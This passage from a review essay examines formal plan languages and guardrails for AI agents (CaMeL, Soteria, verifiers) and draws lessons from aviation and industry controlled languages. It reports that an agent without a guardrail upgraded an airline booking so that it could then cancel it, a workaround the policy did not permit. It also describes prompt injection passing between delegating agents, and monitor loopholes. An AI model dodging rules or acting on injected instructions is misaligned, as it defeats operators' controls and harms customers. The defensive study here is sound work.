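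Some of the harm came from models giving their answer before their reasoning. In another task, models had to join the last letters of several words. With a setting that guarantees valid JSON, GPT-3.5 Turbo put its answer first every time, so it had to answer before it had worked anything out. Strict formats did much less harm when models only had to choose from a fixed list of answers. Sometimes they improved accuracy, which Tam and colleagues attribute to the smaller range of possible answers.

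In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) revisited the question with eleven open models from 2024 to 2026. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. Constrained decoding sets to zero the probability of any token that would break the format, and scales up the others so that they add up to one.

They prove that this can't make the right answer less likely, as long as the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and the format can express the right answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.5, wrong but valid answers 0.3, and invalid answers 0.2. An invalid answer might have five letters when the task calls for four. If the decoder removes all the invalid answers at the point where the model chooses between them and the right one, 0.8 of the probability remains, and the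 right answer's share rises to 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 0.625.

The general formula allows for masking at every step:

```
new probability = old probability ÷ (z₁ × z₂ × ... × z_T)
```

Here z₁ is the total probability that the model gave to permitted tokens at the first step on the way to the right answer, z₂ is the total at the second step, and so on. None of these totals can exceed 1, so dividing by them either raises the result or leaves it unchanged. If the right answer starts with "n" and every other answer starts with "e", the decoder masks the invalid answers only after the model has written "e". Their 0.2 probability then goes to the valid wrong answers, and the right answer stays at 0.5.

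Even a very capable model can't give the right answer in a language that can't express it. For example, an agent that should keep working until a queue is empty can't write that plan in a language without loops. Constrained decoding would still make it write a valid plan, but that plan would be wrong.

The theorem counts a correct answer in the wrong format as wrong. It also takes the reasoning as given, so it doesn't show that models can reason inside a strict format without loss. In the last-letter task, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 77 per cent when it reasoned inside JSON, but reached 90 per cent when it reasoned freely and a second model extracted the answer under constraints. The older Qwen3-8B did better inside JSON, at 78 per cent against 72 per cent for free reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues attribute such gaps to differences in prompts and output formats, because adding the constraint maintained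 or improved accuracy when they held both fixed. Ruling out invalid answers helped more consistently than enforcing the format, with gains of up to 17.4 per cent.

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* that the masking itself does harm. They asked a model to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and put the result in a JSON form with a single answer field. Under constrained decoding it answered 27, the value of 2x − 1, instead of 14. It answered correctly when they let it write a draft in ordinary text before filling in the form. Across six models and four sets of problems, drafting first raised average accuracy from 32.9 to 43.5 per cent.

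Their explanation is that a model left to itself would rarely begin a reply with a bracket and a field name, so forcing it to do so puts it in an unfamiliar position and distorts its later output. However, writing a draft also lets the model work through the problem, so the improvement doesn't show how much harm the masking did by itself.

This disagreement matters little for plan languages, because both papers support letting an agent reason in ordinary language and use the restricted language only for the result. Reasoning freely first doesn't remove the risk that the restricted language can't express the right plan.

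### Translating requests and rules

An agent with a good plan in English still has to translate it faithfully, and somebody has to translate the rules. The review by Dantas and colleagues reports that only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of translations into PDDL kept their meaning. These figures come from a benchmark called Planetarium. The lower one is for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, without special training, and the higher one is for the best model that researchers had trained for the task.

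GPT-4o wrote valid PDDL 96.1 per cent of the time, but about seven in ten of its translations were valid and still wrong. Such errors are especially dangerous because a checker will accept the translation and return a correct result for the wrong problem.

Language models have improved so much since GPT-4o that these percentages are a poor guide to how current models perform. Dantas and colleagues also report a result for the newer GPT-5, which translated plans into formal models so that a checker could decide whether the plans met their specifications. It scored 96.3 per cent on a measure that penalises both missed violations and false alarms, but nobody verified that the formal models kept the meaning of the plans.

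Soteria, a system that checks an agent's plan against formalised company policies, provides some evidence about how hard it is to write such rules correctly. The researchers, He and colleagues, needed 98 rules for three sets of tasks. With a language model writing the first drafts, the rules for each set took a few hours, mostly spent reading the policy and checking the drafts. The researchers still found wrongly encoded and missing rules later, while auditing their results. A company that adopted such rules after one careful reading could easily have missed the same errors.

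Plans are easier to get right than rules in one respect, because a checker can report the problems it finds and the model can try again. In one test on airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini wrote plans in Soteria's language with up to eight retries. Nearly half passed on the first attempt, and 65 of 68 passed in the end. The model could use ready-made, verified procedures for standard jobs such as cancelling a booking. When it had to write everything itself, only 38 of 60 plans passed. A plan that passes obeys the rules but may still not be what the customer asked for.

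Dantas and colleagues also use GRADE, a rating system from medicine, to judge how far readers can trust the field's main findings. Its four levels are High, Moderate, Low and Very Low. A claim starts at High and drops one level each for weak methods, conflicting results, artificial test conditions and too little data. None of the nine main claims stayed at High. Seven, including the PDDL figures, ended at Very Low, a rating that means the true value is likely to differ substantially from the reported one.

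The two claims rated Moderate are that none of 16 agents scored above 60 per cent on a large safety benchmark, and that models translating English into temporal logic get the syntax right more than 90 per cent of the time. These ratings may be too high, because GRADE normally starts observational evidence at Low. The review's original search also missed ten papers that met its criteria, which three of its authors found when they repeated the search in September 2026.

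### Planning before seeing the data

An agent whose whole plan is checked before anything runs must write that plan before its tools return any results. CaMeL, which writes plans in restricted Python, works this way for security. Its planning model never receives outside text, so tool results can determine which branch of the program runs but can't add a step.

Suppose a user asks an agent to read an engineer's report and do whatever it recommends. The planning model can prepare one branch for ordering a spare part and another for booking a repair. If the report recommends shutting down a pump, the program has no step for it and the task fails. An ordinary agent would read the report and shut down the pump. People who plan drives on Mars mostly avoid this problem because they have images of the route before they start.

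Even an expected reply can cause trouble. If a program needs the temperature from a sensor, the planning model must know how the sensor formats its replies before seeing one. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, had to add a full description of each tool's output to get reasonable results from CaMeL. They consider this a modest job that developers need to do only once. That seems fair for a fixed set of sensors and databases, but nobody can describe in advance the layout of every letter or web page an agent might read.

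On AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks in which a coordinating agent delegates work to four specialists, running every agent under CaMeL still cut the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The test used the 112 tasks left after removing 29 that no agent could complete as written. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the loss was 13.4 points. More capable models seem better at writing programs that anticipate what they will find, so the loss may keep shrinking.

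In return, the agents became much harder to hijack. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a second benchmark, MultiAgentDojo, in which some of the outside data contains malicious instructions. CaMeL cut the average share of attacks that succeeded from 12.9 to 0.2 per cent, with 949 test cases for each model in each set-up.

Most of that improvement came from two older models:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent |
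|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On these figures, a company using GPT-5.5 would give up a noticeable share of completed tasks for protection from attacks that never worked anyway. But the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large test in which attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model. CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, so it is most valuable where a single successful attack would do serious damage, as it might with an agent that can make payments.

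### Why safe agents don't add up to a safe group

CaMeL guarantees that only an agent's user can shape its plan. But when one agent delegates to another, the first becomes the second's user, so it can shape the second agent's plan. The few attacks that still succeeded under CaMeL all exploited this gap.

An agent can correctly keep outside text away from its own plan and then include that text in a message to another agent, which treats the whole message as trusted. The second agent may then act on instructions in the outside text, even though both agents have followed their own rules. Similarly, a clerk who must never act on instructions in customers' letters might copy a letter into a memo, and a colleague who acts on the clerk's memos would then follow the customer's instructions.

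Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this gap exists in any hierarchy of two or more agents in which some tool returns untrusted data, unless something restricts what the agents can pass to each other. The proof assumes only that users can make fairly ordinary requests, such as asking an agent to use one tool's result as input to another.

The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into two parts. One part contains instructions for the receiving agent's planning model. The other contains data that the agent's program can use but its planning model never receives. The software that runs the programs rejects any message whose instructions depend on a tool's output. Every agent's possible steps then depend only on the original user's request and other trusted information. No attack in the benchmark succeeded against this version. Scores on AssetOpsBench fell by another 3.2 percentage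 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

A law or company policy that required each agent to submit its own plan for checking could leave the same gap. The checker would also have to track where information came from as it passed between agents.

### Blocking without a way forward

A monitor can block forbidden actions without having a complete plan, but a blocked agent then has to find another way to finish the task. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Verifier Tax*, using 2,970 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and an online shop. An agent succeeded if the company's database ended up in the right state. The safe success rate counts only the successes in which the agent broke no rules, such as the rule against changing a booking before confirming the customer's identity.

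In some set-ups, a language model reviewed each action before the agent carried it out. If it rejected an action, it explained why and the agent could try again. These are the success rates without a verifier and with one that had the company's rules:

| Model and domain | No verifier: all successes | No verifier: safe | Verifier: all successes | Verifier: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
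| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Sah and colleagues also tested a verifier with only general instructions. Its best safe success rate was 5.3 per cent, the only one in the study above 5 per cent.

Blocking didn't cause these low figures, since the safe success rate was never higher without a verifier. Dantas and colleagues list the finding as a claim that enforcement reduces safe success, but the results don't support that claim. They rate the evidence Very Low because it comes from one study in one narrow setting. The "tax" in the title is better understood as extra computing, since agents with a verifier processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text for little or no gain in safety.

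The choice of models explains much of the failure. Both are small, with 20 billion and 9 billion parameters, and neither completed even 30 per cent of the tasks by any means. The same model also planned, acted and verified, so it was likely to miss its own mistakes when verifying.

The most common violation was making up customer or order details instead of getting them from the customer or the database. A language model that reads a proposed action can't easily tell whether an account number is genuine. A program can look for that number in the earlier conversation and database results, a check that Sah and colleagues recommend. Their study is therefore stronger evidence against relying on small language models as verifiers than against formal checking.

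They also report that the verifier stopped 94 per cent of improper proposals in one setting. But their audit later found violations in nearly every successful conversation in that setting, so 94 per cent can't be the verifier's success rate against everything the audit counted as a violation.

If the verifier rejected three proposals in a row, the experiment let the agent carry out the last one anyway. This potentially serious loophole came up in only 28 conversations, and only one of them ended in success. In these conversations, the verifier gave the same reason for all three rejections and the agent failed to act on it, so more attempts probably wouldn't have helped.

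Some systems instead steer the agent towards a permitted action. Agent-C, which Dantas and colleagues include in their review, uses constrained decoding to enforce rules about the order of actions, so the model writes a permitted tool call. With GPT-5, this raised compliance from 83.7 to 100 per cent and task completion from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent. This is the same mechanism as in the theorem about formats, and the gain again depends on the rules permitting a correct action.

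### Soteria's combination of plan and monitor

Soteria gives the agent a checked plan to return to when the monitor blocks an action. Before the agent acts, the Dafny verifier checks that every tool receives valid inputs, every path obeys the company's rules, and the plan never gets stuck. For example, a plan that cancels bookings less than 24 hours old and refuses to cancel those more than 24 hours old has no next step for a booking that is exactly 24 hours old. Plans can't contain cycles, so the verifier doesn't have to handle unlimited loops.

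If the model runs out of retries, Soteria uses the best plan so far and warns the agent about the rules that Dafny couldn't confirm. The agent then sees the plan as a flowchart that shrinks as results come in, and the monitor checks each tool call. In customer conversations, Soteria writes a new plan at every turn, so it has to plan for less in advance than CaMeL does. But because its planner takes in new text as it arrives, Soteria lacks CaMeL's protection against instructions hidden in that text.

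Planning ahead also allows checks that a monitor can't make in time. One rule for file tasks requires the agent to read back every file it writes, and the checker can test whether the plan includes that step.

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four models: 50 airline tasks, 114 for an online shop and 43 longer ones, mostly involving files and documents, from a benchmark called Toolathlon. They compared it with several alternatives, including AgentSpec, which blocks calls that break its rules but has no plan. These are the safe success rates for two of the four models:

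| Model and tasks | No guardrail | AgentSpec | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, airline | 34.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, shop | 20.2% | 19.3% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Toolathlon | 2.3% | 0.0% | 11.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, airline | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, shop | 46.5% | 37.7% | 90.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Toolathlon | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% |

The largest improvement on the airline tasks was Claude Haiku 4.5's, from 30.0 per cent without a guardrail to 70.0 per cent with Soteria.

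Even without a guardrail, Opus 4.6 had a safe success rate of about 50 per cent on the airline and shop tasks, far above any rate in the verifier-tax study. The two studies used different rules and audits, so their figures aren't directly comparable. But the gap suggests that the verifier-tax study's rates below 5 per cent are due more to small models and a strict audit than to blocking in general.

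It is less clear how much of Soteria's advantage comes from checking plans in advance. He et al. added its parts one at a time on the airline tasks. With GPT-5.4-mini, the safe success rate was 44 per cent with an unchecked plan. Verifying the plan raised it to 46 per cent, adding ready-made procedures to 50, and adding the monitor to 60. With Gemini 3 Flash, the corresponding rates were 32, 32, 38 and 62 per cent. The monitor made the biggest difference, while verification alone did little because the agent could still depart from its plan.

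Soteria's lead over AgentSpec was also smaller in a repeat of the airline test. Over five runs with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries, Soteria averaged 50.8 per cent and AgentSpec 48.0, a difference that could be due to chance. The much larger gains with Opus 4.6 come from single runs.

Some of those gains have little to do with safety. In the shop tasks, Opus 4.6 without a guardrail often gathered all the information it needed and then transferred the customer to a human. It made the expected kind of change in only 57 per cent of the tasks that required one. With Soteria it did so in all of them, because the plan specified which change to make and when.

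With Soteria, no agent broke a rule in any of the 207 tasks. However, the monitor enforces the same rules that He and colleagues used for scoring, so this result mainly confirms that the monitor works. It doesn't show that the rules are complete. In one airline task, an agent without a guardrail upgraded a booking to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it. The researchers call this a workaround that the policy doesn't permit, yet their two cancellation rules would allow it if the agent looked up the booking again after the upgrade and confirmed that nobody had flown.

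Strict rules can also stop useful work. On Toolathlon, Opus 4.6 completed 30.2 per cent of tasks without a guardrail, including those where it broke a rule, but only 18.6 per cent with Soteria. Whether that is a good trade depends on the rules. Some violations, such as failing to read a file back after writing it, are often harmless, while others, such as cancelling the wrong person's flight, do real harm.

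Planning at every turn costs money too. An airline task with Opus 4.6 cost about 80 cents with Soteria and 32 cents without a guardrail. On Toolathlon, where one plan covers the whole task, Soteria cut the cost from 97 cents to 43, partly because the agent wasted fewer steps.

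## How controlled languages have fared among people

Experiments on AI agents go back only a few years, but people have been writing in restricted versions of English since 1930. Kuhn surveyed 100 of these languages and rated each from one to five on four scales, including precision, expressiveness and naturalness. Precision is how fully the words alone determine a text's meaning. At level three a program can interpret the language reliably, and at level five every text has exactly one meaning. Expressiveness depends on features such as "every", "not" and if-then rules, and a language at the top level can express anything that one person can communicate to another. Naturalness is closeness to ordinary English. At level four each sentence reads as normal English, but a longer text is clumsy and repetitive.

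The fourth scale, simplicity, measures how short an exact description of the language could be, which has little to do with how easy the language is to learn. Propositional logic gets the top rating because its rules fit on a page. The controlled English used in aircraft manuals gets the lowest because its rules are restrictions on English, which nobody can describe exactly.

| Language | Precision | Expressiveness | Naturalness | Simplicity |
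|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Simplified Technical English (aircraft manuals) | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Caterpillar's two languages (machinery manuals) | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Air traffic phrases | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Ford's Standard Language (assembly instructions) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Attempto Controlled English (translates into logic) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Propositional logic | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

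Across the survey, the more precise languages tend to be simpler and less expressive. Precision has a rank correlation of 0.90 with simplicity and −0.66 with expressiveness, where 1 means that two rankings match perfectly and −1 that they are exact opposites. None of the controlled languages at the top level of expressiveness scores above two for precision, so none combines the full range of English with reliable interpretation by a program. A language can also be both limited in expressiveness and imprecise, as the air traffic phrases show.

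Kuhn wrote before modern language models and saw no complete solution in sight for interpreting English by machine. Programs have since become far better at it, but English is no more precise on this scale, because the meaning of a sentence like "Get rid of those two" still depends on what was said before it.

Of the 43 controlled languages Kuhn counted from industry, 33 aim to help readers understand and only 10 to give texts a formal meaning. Of the 50 academic ones, 45 aim at formal meaning. These counts weight a forgotten prototype the same as a language in daily use, and Kuhn probably missed some industrial ones. Even so, most of industry's experience seems to be with languages that a plan checker couldn't use.

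### Aircraft manuals

In 1979 European airlines asked aircraft manufacturers to look into a shared form of English for maintenance manuals. Some manufacturers wrote in American English, some in British English and some as non-native speakers, and many airlines had to translate parts of the manuals for their own mechanics, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of STEMG, the group that maintains the resulting language. The first version of that language, Simplified Technical English, came out in 1986.

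The current version has 53 writing rules and a dictionary of about 900 approved words, most of them with one meaning and one part of speech. "Fall" means to move down under gravity, so a writer can't use it for a drop in pressure. "Check" is only a noun, so a writer can tell a mechanic to "do a check" but not to "check the lights". Companies can add their own technical nouns and verbs, such as the names of parts, without asking permission, as long as they follow the rules for using them.

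Simplified Technical English is widely used. ASD, the European aerospace and defence association that owns the language, traces its spread to 1986, when ATA 100, the specification that manufacturers' manuals already followed, began to require it. Aviation authorities in the European Union, the United States and China also require it in official directives, and ASD says most maintenance manuals today are written in it. ASD has an interest in claiming success, and a requirement doesn't show how closely writers follow the rules, but the language has outlasted most of its rivals.

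Simplified Technical English puts nearly all the effort on the writer. STEMG, the group that maintains it, expects readers to need only basic English but recommends that writers have advanced English and good technical knowledge of the equipment. The language also needs regular upkeep. The 2025 edition refined more than half the rules and updated 555 dictionary entries, nearly 40 years after the first release. Anyone can propose a change to the core dictionary, but new editions usually come out only every three years.

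Kuhn cites two experiments in which the language significantly improved readers' understanding, and others in which the improvement wasn't significant. The language still isn't precise enough for a program to interpret reliably. Its history shows that an industry can agree on a restricted language when customers ask for one and a shared specification requires it, but this is much weaker evidence that people would accept a language precise enough for a program to check.

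### Caterpillar's two languages

In the early 1970s Caterpillar, which makes earthmoving machines, had more than 20,000 service publications for mechanics who spoke more than 50 languages. Translating everything would have produced over a million publications. The company instead taught the mechanics just enough English to read the manuals, as Verbeke describes in *Caterpillar Fundamental English*. The language had 800 words: 450 nouns, 70 verbs, 180 adjectives and 100 small words such as prepositions. Mechanics learned them in 30 lessons and never had to speak or write them. Pictures in the parts book replaced the names of parts and tools.

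About 85 technical writers received the vocabulary and guidelines in July 1971. Instead of writing that the endplay "should not exceed" a figure, they now wrote that the "maximum endplay" was that figure. Verbeke, who managed service training at Caterpillar, reported that dealers were enthusiastic and thought the system was disciplining writers in a way that earlier attempts had not. He stressed that the writer and the reader had to form a "closed circuit", with the writer using only words the reader had learned.

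Caterpillar dropped the language in 1982, largely because mechanics trained in it could no longer count on the manuals being written in it. Kamprath, Adolphson and colleagues explain in *Controlled Language for Multilingual Document Production* that the company could enforce the guidelines only through laborious editing, and that very few documents complied, especially later on. The documents were still labeled as compliant, so mechanics who had taken the course opened manuals supposedly written for them and couldn't read them.

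The language's vocabulary was also too small for the new high-pressure hydraulics and electronics. Many mechanics weren't learning it, and as many as a quarter left their jobs, taking the training with them. Some growing markets didn't use the Roman alphabet. Customers in many countries took pride in having manuals in their own language, so translation helped sell machines.

In 1991 Caterpillar started again with Carnegie Mellon University and a software company, Carnegie Group. This time it restricted the writers' English so that the manuals could be translated by machine. The new language, Caterpillar Technical English, has around 70,000 terms, nearly 90 times as many as the old one, but the terms are less ambiguous because each has a much narrower meaning. A writer with only 800 words has to use many of them broadly and trust the reader to work out the meaning from context.

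A checking program analyses every sentence and prompts the writer to resolve ambiguities. *Controlled English Advantages for Translated and Original English Documents* (Hayes, Maxwell and Schmandt, 1996) gives the example of the heading "Clean Filters", which could describe filters that are clean or instruct someone to clean them. The designers had hoped to give each term a single meaning, but more than 1,000 terms needed several. "Charge", for instance, can mean to fill a battery with electricity or to pressurise a gas cylinder.

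Enforcement by software worked better than enforcement by editors, though writers still found ways around it. New machines sometimes shipped before anyone had added their parts to the vocabulary, so Caterpillar let writers publish texts about those machines without approval. Kamprath and colleagues report that writers were then tempted to skip the check for any text with a missing term. In response, the company let writers request the term automatically while the program checked the rest of the text. Even then, a sentence could satisfy every rule and still be wrong or incomprehensible.

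The project required about five full-time staff each year at Caterpillar alone from 1992 to 1997, and it significantly reduced the writers' productivity. Hayes and colleagues, who worked for Carnegie Group, report that Caterpillar considered this loss acceptable. Two American dealers who compared old and new texts preferred the new ones, partly because each sentence made sense by itself when they skimmed for information. This is a very small sample, and the test came from the people selling the system.

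Caterpillar was also unusually well suited to a controlled language. It wrote over 100,000 new pages a year, wanted them in up to 35 languages, and had all its writers in one building. At other companies, Hayes and colleagues found scattered writers and much less to translate. Often one department paid for writing and another for translation, so the writing department would have paid for following the rules while the translation department saved money. For Diebold, another customer, Hayes and colleagues designed a looser language that human translators could work with and that would bring some benefit even if writers only partly followed it.

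### Languages with a formal meaning

Ford has gone further and used a restricted language that a program can interpret. Since 1990 its engineers have written assembly instructions in Standard Language, in which each sentence is a command starting with a main verb, such as "OBTAIN ENGINE BLOCK HEATER ASSEMBLY FROM STOCK". The program checks the grammar, lists what the job requires and calculates how long the work will take. Kuhn found that Ford was still using and extending the language more than 20 years later.

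This is the closest industrial precedent for an AI plan language, because the engineers write down a sequence of actions that a program can analyse before anyone carries them out. The language is at the lowest level of expressiveness, which is enough for a factory where the company knows all the parts and operations in advance, but few office assistants work in such a predictable place.

Attempto Controlled English, an academic language first presented in 1996, covers a much wider range of topics and translates automatically into logic. One of Kuhn's examples is "A customer owns a card that is invalid or that is damaged." In simplified notation, the translation is:

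```
∃x ∃y: customer(x) ∧ card(y) ∧ owns(x, y)
       ∧ (invalid(y) ∨ damaged(y))
```

Here ∃ means "there is" and ∨ means "or". Software always translates the same sentence in the same way, so a writer can find out exactly how a program will interpret it. But the translation doesn't always determine what follows from a sentence. For plurals and words like "must", a program often needs background rules that the language doesn't supply. Rules for AI agents often use "must", so anyone writing them in Attempto would also have to choose and validate those background rules.

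NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) is more specialised. An engineer states each requirement in a fixed order: when it applies, which component it concerns, how soon that component must respond and what it must do. For example, an engineer might write, "When fuel is low, the controller shall within two seconds sound an alarm." FRET translates the sentence into temporal logic, which a checker can use directly.

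Kuhn mentions uses of Attempto in rule systems, machine translation and editors for organising concepts. Attempto has also influenced more later languages than any other recent design. The number of people who use Attempto or FRET in their daily work is unconfirmed, as is the amount of training they need to write in them. Sentences that look like English take little or no training to read, but writing them is harder because the writer has to know which ordinary sentences the language excludes.

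Software can remove some of that difficulty. Instead of typing sentences, users of a system called Drafter start with something like "Schedule this event by applying this method" and replace each placeholder with a permitted option, so they can't produce an invalid sentence. Constrained decoding does much the same for a language model. Either way, the option chosen can be valid but not express the intended meaning.

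### Fixed phrases and plain language in the air

Pilots and air traffic controllers use set phrases with many of the same aims, but they must speak them, often in a second language and under time pressure. The American version has more than 300 fixed sentence patterns. International rules prescribe how to pronounce numbers, so that three becomes "tree" and nine becomes "niner". Pilots read instructions back to the controller. The pilots' federation IFALPA considers this a check that the pilot heard the instruction correctly and that the controller gave the intended one.

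ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, requires pilots and controllers to use a standard radio phrase wherever one exists and plain language only where none will serve. ICAO's *Manual of Radiotelephony* (2007) adds that plain language, like the standard phrases, should be clear, concise and unambiguous.

Compliance with standard aviation phrasing is far from perfect. In a survey of pilots described by the Flight Safety Foundation, 44 per cent encountered non-standard phrasing at least once on every flight, and 42 per cent never reported it. Most of these lapses presumably do no harm, since flights land safely every day, but a crew that uses the wrong word in an emergency may not get the help it needs.

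On 25 January 1990, bad weather in New York forced Avianca flight 52 from Colombia to circle in three places for a total of 77 minutes. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Avianca, the Airline of Columbia, Boeing 707-321B, HK 2016, Fuel Exhaustion* (1991), reconstructs what the crew and controllers said. At 20:44 the first officer told a controller "I think we need priority". Two minutes later he added that the plane could wait only about five more minutes and no longer had enough fuel to reach Boston, its alternative airport.

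A second controller, who was about to phone the next unit to arrange the handover, later said that he hadn't heard part of the message about Boston. He told the next unit only that the flight could circle for five more minutes. The controllers then let it continue towards Kennedy Airport and thought they had met the crew's request, while the crew apparently thought the controllers understood how little fuel was left. For the next half-hour, controllers handled the flight routinely and had it fly a full circle to keep it apart from other planes.

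At 21:23 the crew abandoned their first attempt to land because they couldn't see the runway. The captain ordered the first officer, in Spanish, to tell the controllers that they had an emergency. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1991), a later letter to the US aviation regulator, records that the first officer instead acknowledged an instruction and added that "we're running out of fuel", without using the word "emergency". When the captain asked whether he had passed on the message, the first officer said he had. A controller proposed a route that would take the plane 15 miles from the airport before it turned back, and asked if that was all right with the fuel. The first officer answered, "I guess so thank you very much". The engines began to fail at 21:32, and 73 of the 158 people on board died in the crash.

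Controllers later told investigators that they would have responded immediately to "Mayday", "pan, pan, pan" or "emergency". They would do their best for a flight that asked for "priority", but the word required no specific response. Avianca's procedures and bulletins from Boeing, which built the plane, both used "priority" for low fuel. One Avianca captain testified that the airline's instructors had left Boeing's training with the impression that "priority" and "emergency" meant the same to controllers.

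The NTSB blamed the 1990 crash of Avianca 52 mainly on the crew, who mismanaged their fuel and failed to report an emergency. It listed the lack of standard terms for minimum and emergency fuel as a contributing factor. Board member Christopher Hart disagreed about the terms, arguing that "Mayday" and "emergency" already existed and the pilots failed to use them (quoted in US Deadly Events, *1990 — Jan 25, Avianca #52 runs out of fuel and crashes*).

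Hart is right about the last ten minutes, when the captain had already chosen the right word and the first officer didn't pass it on. The majority has a better case about the earlier exchange, when the crew were seriously short of fuel but may not yet have thought of it as an emergency. The NTSB suggested defining "emergency low fuel", for example, to mean that 20 minutes of fuel remain. With a definition like this, the crew would have had a threshold for speaking up, and the controllers would have known how long the crew had.

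"We're running out of fuel" was also correct English, but it failed partly because nobody asked how soon. The NTSB found that the controllers had handled the flight properly given the information they had, but it recommended that controllers be told to ask for clarification whenever a message might indicate an emergency. It also blamed much of the crew's failure to communicate on their limited English and knowledge of standard terms. A foreign captain testified about pilots who flew to the United States with "200-word vocabularies", though he may have been exaggerating.

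Set phrases don't help such pilots when something happens that no phrase covers, so the language test covers plain language as well as set phrases. Since 5 March 2008, ICAO has required pilots and controllers on international routes to reach at least level four of six in the language they use on the radio. A speaker at level two can manage only isolated words and memorised phrases, while one at level four can paraphrase when a word is missing, clear up misunderstandings and cope with an unexpected turn of events. People at level four should repeat the test every three years and those at level five every six, while experts at level six don't have to.

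### What carries over to AI agents

Many of the problems that made Caterpillar's first controlled language fail don't apply to AI. An AI agent doesn't need 30 lessons, won't leave for another employer once trained, and doesn't tire of following the rules. Constrained decoding can also guarantee that its statements have the correct form, which Caterpillar's editors never managed. It can't guarantee that they have the correct meaning, since GPT-4o has produced PDDL translations that were valid but wrong.

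The vocabulary would still need upkeep. Whenever a company gives its agent a new tool, somebody has to define what the tool does before a checker can assess plans that use it. Caterpillar struggled to find people for the equivalent job, which required knowledge of both the machines and the language. A company rushing to launch a product would also have the same reason Caterpillar had to let work through unchecked, even if its agents were patient.

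Some companies turned down a strict language because one department would pay for it and another would benefit. Similarly, an AI developer pays for formal plans, but much of the benefit goes to people who would otherwise have suffered an accident. Voluntary adoption is likely to be patchy in such cases, which is an argument for a legal requirement like the one that helped Simplified Technical English spread.

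A plan language also needs a way to handle situations its designers didn't foresee. An agent could write one step in plain English and let the checker examine the others, much as Caterpillar's method sets aside an unknown word and checks the rest. This is riskier in a plan, because an unknown action could undo anything the checker has established about the other steps, whereas an unknown noun in a manual rarely changes the sentences around it. The agent would have to get a person's approval for that step, or the checker would have to limit which tools the step could use.

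An agent might also learn to use plain English for things it could have stated formally, if people approve such steps more readily than the checker does. Aviation has a suitable rule against this, but pilots often don't report lapses. Software could record every use of plain English, and people could look for cases where a formal statement was available. The agent should also have something like "Mayday", a fixed statement that it has no permitted way to continue, with a fixed response. The word "priority" didn't oblige the controllers to do anything in particular, though it sounds urgent to an ordinary English speaker.

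Pilots use set phrases for routine exchanges and need plain language most when something unexpected happens, which is often when the stakes are highest. The middle position would instead require an agent to use the formal language for consequential actions, including those its designers never thought of. An office assistant that can't express the right action in that language can usually stop and ask someone, but an agent steering a vehicle or balancing a power grid may not have time. It would need a fallback that people have approved in advance, like the backup system Dalrymple and colleagues propose for self-driving cars.

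## Attempts to write law in formal languages

Industry's controlled languages mostly describe machines and how to work on them. Rules for AI agents are more like law, because they set out what someone may, must or must not do, usually with exceptions. In 1956 the legal scholar Layman Allen proposed using symbolic logic to remove ambiguity from statutes. *Catala*, a paper on a programming language for law, recounts that he worked out a truth table by hand to prove that two sections of the US tax code were equivalent (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021).

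### The British Nationality Act as a program

The British Nationality Act 1981 defines who is a British citizen. In the summer of 1983 Fariba Sadri, a student at Imperial College London, translated about 50 of its 73 pages into logic in two months, without expert legal help. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes the resulting program of about 500 rules. The team chose this act partly because it was fairly self-contained and had no case law yet to complicate it.

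Slightly reworded, its first rule is:

> Someone born in the United Kingdom after the act takes effect is a British citizen if, at the time of the birth, either parent is a British citizen or is settled in the country.

In simplified notation, the logical version is:

```
acquires_citizenship(x, y)
  if   born_in_UK(x)
  and  date_of_birth(x, y)
  and  y is on or after 1 January 1983
  and  has_qualifying_parent(x, y)

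has_qualifying_parent(x, y)
  if   parent(z, x) and citizen(z, y)

has_qualifying_parent(x, y)
  if   parent(z, x) and settled_in_UK(z, y)
```

Here x is the person, y is a date and z is a parent. The program works backwards from the conclusion. When a user asks whether Peter is a citizen, it looks for a rule that would make him one, checks that rule's conditions in turn, and asks the user for any facts it can't derive, such as where Peter was born and who his father is. The user can ask why it needs a fact or how it reached its answer.

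Sergot and colleagues found less ambiguity in the act than they had expected. They had more trouble with later sections that forced them to change rules they had already written. One section recognises a man as the father of his legitimate children only, and another lets a child become legitimate when the parents marry. A man can therefore become a child's legal parent years after the birth, so "z is a parent of x" needs a date, and so does every rule that mentions parents. Once there were hundreds of rules, it was largely a matter of luck whether a change was easy to make.

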